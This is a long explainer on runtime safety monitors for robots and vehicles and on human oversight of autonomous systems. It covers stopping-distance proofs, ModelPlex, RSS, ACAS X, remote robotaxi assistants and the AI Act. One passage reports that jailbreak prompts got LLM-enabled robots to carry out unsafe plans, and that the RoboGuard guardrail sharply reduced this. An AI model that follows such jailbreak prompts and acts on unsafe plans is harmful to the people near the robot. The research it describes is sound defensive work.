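Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s², accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s² and checks every 0.2 seconds. Before the next check, it could travel 0.31 metres and reach 1.6 m/s, and it would then need 0.85 metres to stop. The limit is therefore about 1.16 metres. The calculation uses 1.6 m/s, even though the robot is not supposed to exceed 1.5 m/s, because the planner is unverified and may command a higher speed.

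| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Dry, level pavement, stationary obstacle | 1.16 m |
| Distance reading wrong by up to 0.2 m | 1.36 m |
| Wet pavement, braking of only 1.0 m/s² | 1.59 m |
| One check arrives 0.2 seconds late | 1.60 m |
| Pedestrian approaching at 1.5 m/s | 3.06 m |

A monitor with the dry setting is unsafe in the rain. It would approve a command 1.17 metres from the obstacle, which the robot could then hit at about 0.9 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it covers only robots whose brakes achieve the stated deceleration b. A downhill slope of 1 in 20 would have much the same effect as rain, since gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s².

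Moving obstacles raise the question of who is to blame for a collision. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot passively safe if it always stops before any contact, so a collision can happen only when someone runs into the stationary robot. This is a weak guarantee, because the robot could stop right in front of a cyclist. A "passive friendly" robot also leaves other people enough room to react and stop. For a cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², this increases the required distance from 7.5 metres to 17.5. The builder should record which definition it chose, because under passive safety a cyclist who hits the robot could be considered at fault despite having done nothing wrong.

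Neither definition helps if a hedge hides the cyclist. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) includes a robot model with a limited field of view. This robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it made its decision. If the hedge hid everything more than a metre ahead, the delivery robot would have to slow to about 1.36 m/s on a dry pavement. The model also keeps the state at the moment of the decision to determine who was at fault in a collision. A real log should record that state and the edge of the visible area.

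### One rejected command

Suppose the robot approaches a scooter that the planner has mistaken for a shadow. At 1.40 metres, the planner proposes to continue at 1.5 m/s, and the monitor approves because the scooter is still beyond the 1.16-metre limit. A fifth of a second later, the scooter is 1.10 metres away, and the monitor rejects the same proposal. The fallback applies the brakes, and the robot stops a second later, after travelling another 75 centimetres, 35 centimetres from the scooter.

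This works only if the monitor takes the distance directly from the lidar. If it used the planner's list of objects, which doesn't include the scooter, it would approve every command until the impact. For a similar reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex approach to perception, pairing machine learning with a safety component.

| What to log | In this example | What it can help establish |
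|---|---|---|
| The proposed command and the planner's version | Continue at 1.5 m/s, version 4.2 | Whether the planner would have caused a collision |
| The monitor's inputs and their source | 1.10 m from the lidar, 1.5 m/s from the wheels | Whether the monitor had information that the planner lacked |
| The rule and its settings | b = 1.5, A = 0.5, ε = 0.2, limit 1.16 m | Whether the settings suited the conditions |
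| The verdict and its time | Rejected, 14:03:07.2 | Whether the check was on time |
| The fallback's command | Brake at 1.5 m/s² | Whether the fallback did what its designers intended |
| The measured motion | Stopped in 0.75 m | Whether the brakes were as good as the proof assumed |
| The return of control | Remote assistant, 14:04:30 | Whether anyone looked into the cause |

Without the first row, the log would show only that the robot stopped short of a scooter. The manufacturer would have no reason to examine the planner, which might make the same mistake the next day in front of something the lidar can't detect.

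The robot should also log the margin by which each command passes, which was 24 centimetres at the first of these checks. If the typical margin shrinks after a software update, an engineer can investigate before the monitor has to intervene.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every control cycle. A frozen computer could stop both. One precaution is to fit brakes that engage automatically if the monitor's signal stops. Someone also has to confirm that no command can bypass the monitor, for instance by deliberately sending an unsafe one on a test track.

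### Deriving the monitor from the proof

An engineer who writes the stopping condition into the monitor by hand might leave out a term or forget an assumption. The ModelPlex method instead generates the monitor from the proof.

The proof starts from a model that combines the controller's discrete decisions with the robot's continuous motion. The statement to be proved has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the model α. For the delivery robot, P could be that it starts at rest and away from any obstacle, and Q that it is not touching one. The model is a loop in which the controller makes a choice and the robot then moves for up to ε seconds. The controller may always brake, may keep the robot still if it has stopped, and may accelerate on a new curve only if the stopping condition holds. The model doesn't specify which of these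 options the controller chooses, so the proof covers every planner that follows these rules.

The researchers then look for a property that each pass through the loop preserves. Here it is d > v²/(2b), which means the robot could stop in time if it braked at once. The property holds at the start and every permitted choice keeps it true, so it holds after any number of passes.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to apply such a proof to a real machine. The monitor takes the measured state at two successive moments and tests whether the model could have produced the second from the first. If so, the proof covers that step. The model contains differential equations and open choices, which are too awkward to evaluate on a moving robot, so a theorem prover converts it into arithmetic beforehand. For the robot among moving obstacles, the resulting test requires that the obstacle is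 no faster than the model allows, the controller has reset its clock, and the command matches one of the permitted choices.

The same method can compare the robot's motion with the model, which helps with the wet pavement. If the robot brakes for 0.2 seconds, the model predicts that it will lose 0.3 m/s. If it loses only 0.2 m/s, the proof no longer applies. However, the robot detects this only after it starts to brake, when it may already be too close to stop. It could instead brake briefly at the start of each trip and whenever rain begins, while nothing is in front of it.

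Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the fallback is safe holds only if there is a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Without that limit, the monitor can still detect a mismatch when it takes a measurement and trigger the fallback, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to keep the system safe.

### A rule about fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns a similar inequality into a rule about who is to blame for a road accident. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. A car following another must keep a distance of at least

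v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car must be able to brake at b_r or harder, and the front car will brake no harder than b_f. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops, and the rest is the robot's stopping condition in a different form. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 19.3 metres.

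If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder once its response time is over. If it doesn't and a crash follows, it is at fault. But if another car cuts in ten metres ahead and the car behind responds properly, the car that cut in is at fault because it made the gap unsafe. An investigator therefore needs to know when the gap became unsafe and what each car did after that. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS model and uses ModelPlex to connect the proof to concrete measurements.

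The main criticism is that the guarantee depends on values that vary along the road, as Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). If the rear car is on a wet patch and can brake at only 3.5 m/s² while the front car is on dry asphalt, the minimum gap rises from 19.3 metres to 30.3. A fixed gap of 19 metres would therefore sometimes be too short for the rear car to stop in time, but increasing it to 30 would invite other drivers to cut in.

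In reply, the same paper proposes dividing the operating domain into many small domains, such as "wet and level" or "dry and downhill", each with its own values. The proof then holds within each one, provided the car recognises which one it is in. This seems sensible, though it moves the uncertainty to the recognition step, where mistakes are still possible. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.

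Another objection is that a car can follow every rule and still be in a fatal crash. The Mobileye researchers reply that no car can promise absolute safety, because others can always drive into it. Their rules also require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. However, Mobileye had an obvious interest in a rule that can clear its own products of blame, and no court has to accept the formula. A later standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), lists assumptions that models of this kind should cover but does not fix their values, so someone still has to choose the values and answer for them.

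### Unsafe advice in an aircraft system

The best evidence that this kind of analysis finds real problems comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb, descend or hold back when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from a large table of scores that engineers calculated by optimisation, so nobody can read the reasoning behind any one entry. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to compare version 13 of the table with a proof.

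The researchers first proved which positions and speeds are safe for each piece of advice. "Safe" means that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, and that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds. They then tested the table's advice at every stored point. In a longer paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report that this test covered 648 billion combinations and took about eight days on ten 48-core computers.

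Their strictest test assumed that the pilot would follow the first piece of advice indefinitely. The table failed it in about 15 billion cases, nearly 8% of the 196 billion to which the test applied. A case counted only if some other advice would have passed. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots too early and strengthens its advice later. When the researchers allowed for a second piece of advice, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on how the pilot behaved, or at most 0.14% of the combinations. This percentage is not the probability of a collision, because the table covers rare encounters as thoroughly as common ones.

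In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, they will pass in 20 seconds with about 560 feet between them, because the first will have climbed 660 feet and the second descended 500. ACAS X issues an advisory for the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass only about 30 feet apart, unless the system changes the advisory in time. The ACAS X team had found this fault independently through simulation and was already correcting it.

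The analysis tested only the stored points, but ACAS X fills in the values between them. In an actual encounter, the other pilot may also turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may make the worst possible move. The game must still limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

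### The F-16's automatic recovery

Unlike ACAS X, which can only advise, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a runtime monitor, with the pilot as the complex controller it monitors. They describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, with the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

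Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests were independent, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the rescue in May was its fourth. Defence Blog reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. Those figures don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s.

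According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. A wrong height on the map or a false position could therefore make it fail even if its calculations were correct, so someone has to be accountable for the map as well as the software.

### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

The F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore aimed to make it "nuisance free". It acts only at the last moment, when a pilot who was awake and paying attention would already have pulled up.

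The delivery robot makes 3,000 decisions per delivery, so a monitor that wrongly rejected one command in a thousand would stop it three times on each trip. Some false alarms come from the proof. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along two fixed axes and use the larger figure. An obstacle 1.6 metres away on the diagonal then counts as 1.13 metres away, and the robot brakes although it has enough room.

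Crowds are harder to deal with. If a pedestrian a metre away might walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot may travel at only about 0.4 m/s, so it would barely make progress on a busy pavement.

The operator will be tempted to loosen the rule, because raising the assumed braking deceleration b from 1.5 to 2.0 would cut the limit from 1.16 metres to 0.95 and prevent many stops, although the brakes would be no better. Uber's engineers reduced false alarms by suppressing emergency braking for one second in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Every change to a monitor's settings should therefore be recorded with the name of the person who approved it and the measurements that justify it.

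Safer ways to cut false alarms include having the filter slow the robot instead of stopping it, and using a better sensor, which reduces the allowance for error. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier design in which the safe controller sends some information back to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

The fallback can also be dangerous. Stopping is usually safe on a pavement, but a robot that brakes halfway across a road may stop in front of a car. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over automatically after a collision. The delivery robot could have a separate fallback for crossings that takes it to the nearer kerb unless something is in the way. But this fallback has to choose a direction and look for traffic, so it is much harder to verify than braking.

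*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback controller while the machine runs, so nobody has to verify it in advance. Before each step, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands meant to bring the machine to safety. A monitor tests whether the machine would stay safe if it carried out one more command from the complex controller and then this sequence. If not, the machine carries out the last sequence that passed. This works only if the monitor's predictions are right. In simulation, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

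### Plans from general-purpose models

Some robots now take their plans from language models, or from vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and an instruction into movements. Ando argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that engineers should treat such a model's output as "a proposal, not a command". Under this scheme, the model must fill in a form called the Action Proposal Contract, which other software can inspect and reject.

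For the delivery robot, the form might list the task (taking a parcel to the door of number 41), the verified skill to use (climbing ramps), a speed limit of 0.8 m/s, and the condition that the gate is open. It would also include the model's confidence in its position, whether a person must approve, what to do if a check fails, and an identifier for the log. The proposal might expire after 500 milliseconds, in which time the robot could travel 40 centimetres. Without an expiry time, the robot might act on a plan made before a child stepped in front of it. Ando has not tested the scheme in an experiment.

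A plan can fail in ways that a stopping rule can't detect. A robot could keep a safe distance from everyone while carrying a stolen bag out of a shop. Ando therefore checks separately whether the goal is harmful and whether this robot may pursue it at this place and time, before checking its motion. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether a command leaves the rest of the journey possible. Each turn might be safe, but together the turns could leave the robot without enough battery to get off a bridge.

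Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues tested rule-checking of this kind in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). Their system, RoboGuard, uses a separate language model to turn general safety rules into precise ones for the robot's surroundings. For example, "Do not block emergency exits" might become a ban on stopping in one particular doorway. A formal method then checks the proposed plan against these rules and changes the plan where it conflicts with them. When the researchers attacked the robots with prompts designed to get round their safety training, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robots worse at safe tasks.

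Even after this large drop, an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed. The formal step guarantees only that the plan obeys the precise rules. If the language model omits the doorway from those rules, a plan to park there passes. The log should therefore keep the general rule, the precise version and the plan, so that an investigator can tell whether the translation or the check failed.

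Checks like these are still uncommon. A 2026 survey by Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four fields where it examined AI agents: power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks.

### Giving each assumption an owner

Proofs used to be too expensive for most builders, but this is changing quickly. In 2016, Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover that completed 85% of the proof steps automatically, and they supplied the rest by hand. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how engineers can change a verified model, such as the one for ACAS X, and carry the existing proof over to the new version. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs that would once have taken specialists months or years.

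Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions more accurate. A theorem prover will accept a braking figure of either 1.5 or 15 m/s², but using one can at least force people to state their assumptions. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a dropped ball. The claim that the ball will never bounce higher than its starting point seems obvious but is false as stated, because the ball might have started with an upward push. The proof succeeds only after someone adds further conditions, such as that the ball starts at rest.

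Each assumption in the delivery robot's proof can become an audit item with evidence and an owner:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve at least b | Weekly stopping tests on wet and dry surfaces and on the steepest permitted slope | Operator's workshop manager |
| The motors never exceed A | A full-power test of each software release | Manufacturer's release manager |
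| Checks never come more than ε apart | The longest interval in each day's log, not the average | Manufacturer's safety engineer |
| The distance reading is accurate to within 0.2 m | A daily reading of a target at a known distance | Operator's depot manager |
| Nobody approaches faster than the model allows | Speeds of pedestrians and cyclists in the stored traces | Manufacturer's safety engineer |
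| Every command passes through the monitor | A deliberately unsafe command after each update | Manufacturer's release manager |
| The fallback suits the place | A review of each crossing before it joins the permitted route | Operator's delivery manager |

The evidence has to match the conditions in which the robot works. A stopping test on the dry depot floor in June does not support a braking figure for a wet pavement in November. The interval between checks needs similar care. If one check in a thousand were late, the average interval would barely change, but the robot would need the longer stopping distance about 18 times an hour.

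Each owner also needs to know what to do when an assumption fails. If the workshop measures braking of 1.3 m/s² on a robot set to 1.5, it can replace the brakes, or the safety engineer can raise the limit from 1.16 metres to 1.30 until the brakes are replaced. The workshop manager should be able to keep the robot in the depot until one of them has acted.

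## Placing people where they can approve, supervise or stop the machine

A runtime monitor can brake the delivery robot within a fraction of a second, but it can't determine whether a police officer's raised hand means "stop" or "come this way". The operator needs people to make judgements like that, and has to place them at points in the loop where they have enough time to do so.

### Four forms of oversight

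A person can approve an action before the machine takes it, supervise the machine and intervene if necessary, assist it remotely when it signals for help, or review its actions afterwards.

| Form | Time the person needs | What the person should see | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Seconds to minutes, while the robot stands still | The proposed action, live views of the road, and how far those views reach | The question and images on the screen, when they appeared, the answer and its expiry time |
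| Supervision with power to intervene | About 2 seconds if already watching, 5 or more if not | Live video, speed, planned path and warnings | Which robot was on the screen, each warning, each command and the robot's response |
| Remote assistance on request | The wait for a free assistant, then perhaps a minute | Why the robot stopped, the moments before it did, and the available options | The times of the request, the first view and the reply, what was on the screen, the advice, and whether the robot followed it |
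| Review afterwards | Minutes to weeks | The full record, including what the first person saw | Which record the reviewer examined, the finding and any change that followed |

A person could not approve all 3,000 decisions in a ten-minute delivery, because at two seconds each this would take 100 minutes. Approval suits the few decisions that the robot can stand still and wait for, such as whether to cross a road. Approvals should also expire. If an assistant approves a crossing and the robot then waits eight seconds for a pram to pass, the road may no longer be clear.

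An entry that reads "approved by assistant 7" is of little use to an investigator. If the video had frozen four seconds earlier, the assistant approved a crossing on a road that only looked empty. The log should therefore record both when the camera took each image and when the image reached the screen. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and links the session to that person's user ID, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. May Mobility, another of the seven companies that replied to questions from US senator Edward Markey, says it records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them after a session ends. A screen recording is probably the better evidence of what the person knew, though the raw data could show what the screen left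 out.

### How long a person takes to respond

The two-second response time applies to a supervisor who is already watching the right robot. A supervisor looking elsewhere might need five seconds to regain awareness, during which the robot would travel 7.5 metres and make 25 more decisions. With a video delay of 0.3 seconds and 0.75 metres of braking, it would stop after about 8.7 metres. The runtime monitor can stop it within 1.16 metres on dry pavement. The supervisor could stop the robot before it reached wet concrete 20 metres ahead, but not in time to avoid a child who stepped out three metres in front of it.

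Experiments with drivers suggest that five seconds is a reasonable assumption for some tasks but too short for others. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean response time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those drivers faced an emergency. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 for those who had been reading. If a builder allows only the median time, half of all takeovers will come too late. In 26 seconds, the delivery robot would travel 39 metres.

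Taking the controls is also easier than understanding the scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, and someone deciding whether a robot can cross a road needs to judge speed.

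Asking people to watch constantly doesn't solve the problem. In a 1948 study, Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. A supervisor of reliable robots has a similar job, with far fewer events to report.

People who keep watching the machine may still trust it too much. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automation did not respond to. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some of their 80 students an automated aid for monitoring a simulated flight. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly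 only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and read the instruments themselves.

None of these people were supervising a pavement robot. A remote supervisor would probably do somewhat worse than a driver, because they have a narrower view and cannot feel the machine move, but a robot at walking pace gives them more time to react than a car would.

### One assistant and twenty robots

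With remote assistance, a person doesn't have to watch the robots constantly, but requests for help can queue. Suppose the operator raises the number of robots per assistant from 12 to 20. If each robot sends a request every 30 minutes on average, 40 requests arrive per hour. Each takes an average of one minute to handle, so the assistant is busy two thirds of the time.

The average wait in the standard single-server queue is ρ/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which requests arrive, μ is the rate at which the assistant can handle them and ρ = λ/μ. Here that is (2/3)/(60 − 40) hours, or two minutes. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly (with many short and a few long), that the assistant takes requests in order, and that no robot withdraws its request. The estimate is slightly too high because a robot already in the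 queue can't send a second request.

| Robots per assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Some waits are also much longer than the average. With 20 robots, about one request in eight, or 40 in an eight-hour shift, waits more than five minutes. If two assistants took requests from a common pool of 40 robots, each would be just as busy, but the average wait would fall to 48 seconds.

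The weakest assumption is that requests are independent. If a burst water main makes all 20 robots request help at once, the last will wait about 19 minutes. Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. One call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were calling a telephone line separate from the assistance queue, but Waymo wrote in a blog post that month that a spike in requests to confirm dark traffic lights had also created a backlog and delayed some replies.

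An operator can limit such a backlog by running fewer machines. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre.

A person who answers a robot's requests for help can free it when it is stuck or stop it from attempting a doubtful crossing, provided that it can wait somewhere safe. The person can't correct an error that the robot doesn't notice. For example, a robot that mistakes a scooter for a shadow sends no request, so it could hit the scooter before anyone is alerted.

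### What is known about robotaxi assistants

Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent if every vehicle is on the road, whereas Cruise said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Seventy agents work a combined 4,200 minutes per hour, and Waymo gave about 2,400 rides per hour, so agents could have spent at most 1.8 minutes on the average ride. By November the company was giving more than half a million rides a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

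This upper limit reveals little about how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies refused to disclose that figure. Waymo also treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential. It replied that advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. An outsider therefore can't use the queue formula to check whether Waymo has enough staff.

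At most of these companies, assistants can only advise. They might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry, and the vehicle decides whether to follow the advice. Tesla is the main exception. It says in its reply that staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

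About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this an unnecessary risk. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a stationary car needs advice and the person takes several seconds to answer, but it matters more when the person is driving the car directly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour would travel 1.3 metres in that time.

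Working conditions also vary by company. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the software then stops sending them requests.

California adopted the first detailed state rules for remote assistants in April 2026. Assistants must hold a driving licence, which can be foreign, and manufacturers may assign them only the types of request they have trained for. They must also be able to immobilise the vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not cap the number of vehicles per assistant, but manufacturers must explain how they decide how many assistants to have available. An auditor could at least compare that explanation with the recorded waits. A separate DMV article extends the rules from test vehicles to those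 in commercial service.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant can also make a safe situation worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

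The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but this car did not. The senator's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main cause, because the agent worked in the United States, where delays are shorter, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. It is more useful to ask why a single "No" could override whatever had made the car stop. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

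A builder could require a second opinion whenever a person's answer would remove a safety precaution. If two assistants each wrongly clear one bus in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly clear the same bus only once in ten thousand. Their errors would not be independent if they saw the same blurred image, so the second assistant should get another camera view or a longer clip.

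Assistants are more dependable after the vehicle has stopped. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica had already braked by itself when it hit a student. According to the NTSB, an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can be blamed for the behaviour of an automated system over which they had little control. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

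One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control room light went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the designers had given them a misleading display, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Elish also discusses later cases, including the safety operator in the Tempe crash.

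Case studies can't show how common this is, and Elish picked hers to illustrate the idea. Awad and colleagues (2020) provide some experimental support in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People who read descriptions of crashes involving shared control tended to blame the human more than the machine when both made mistakes.

A remote assistant could easily become a moral crumple zone. Suppose an assistant approves a road crossing and a car hits the robot. If the car was beyond the camera's range at the time, the assistant could not have seen it, but a log that contains only the approval makes the assistant look careless. If the car was plainly visible and the assistant clicked "yes" without looking, the assistant deserves some of the blame. An investigator needs the images the assistant was shown to tell these cases apart.

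How companies measure agents and respond to their mistakes also matters. In its reply, Waymo says it measures agents on correctness and handling time, and that a mistake leads to "instant decertification" until the agent has completed more training. Removing someone who made a dangerous error may be sensible, but it doesn't fix a confusing question or reduce pressure to answer quickly. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. In Austin, the school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled its software in December over the problem, which suggests that one agent's answer was not the only thing wrong.

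### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

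Neither condition requires anyone to operate the controls. A robot that always stops at the kerb because its designers want to protect pedestrians could satisfy tracking with nobody watching. Even with a full-time supervisor, a robot could fail a condition if it doesn't respond to what matters or the supervisor can't intervene in time.

Children were still boarding, which was the reason to wait, but the Austin car responded to the agent's answer instead. It therefore failed the tracking condition at that moment, and adding a person to the loop had made the system less responsive to the right reason.

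Tracing is harder to judge. The agent gave the answer but may not have known that the car would act on it without any further check. The manager who approved that rule probably understood the system better, so tracing could lead to the manager instead. The condition offers some protection against a moral crumple zone because an inquiry that applies it has to establish what the agent understood, as well as who gave the answer. How much understanding is enough is still a matter of judgement, and the paper doesn't provide a measure.

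The delivery robot's operator could test both conditions before the first trip. To test tracking, it could check whether the robot follows deliberately wrong advice on a closed course. To test tracing, it could ask each assistant what happens after they press "yes" and compare the answers with what the software does.

### Article 14 and the weapons directive

Two official texts turn these ideas into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems but not military ones. Like the Act's logging duty, it does not apply yet. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, and the text below is from the January 2023 version.

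| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| What the person must be able to do | Understand its limits, notice problems, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it safely | Understand its status, and activate or deactivate its functions by clear procedures |
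| Checks before use | The provider builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the deployer | Testing, and for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding |
| Approval of each action | Not generally required | Not generally required |
| Legal status | Binding law, with fines | Internal policy, which the department can waive or change |

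Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. It also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning alone would probably do little, since drivers in Victor's study were looking straight at the object and still hit it. For certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum response time, so a deployer could comply on paper by giving one remote assistant a stop button and twenty robots to oversee.

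The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Control over such a weapon therefore relies more on decisions made in advance. A commander sets limits of time and place, and a weapon that can't complete its task within them must stop or seek further input from an operator. Some defences against fast missile attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and can halt an engagement. That exemption makes sense because these defences must act quickly, but it relies on a supervisor when there is the least time to intervene.

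A builder of delivery robots could borrow from both Article 14, which describes what an assistant's screen and controls should make possible, and the directive, which gives named senior people the job of deciding whether the machine should be on the street.

### Should a person make every consequential decision?

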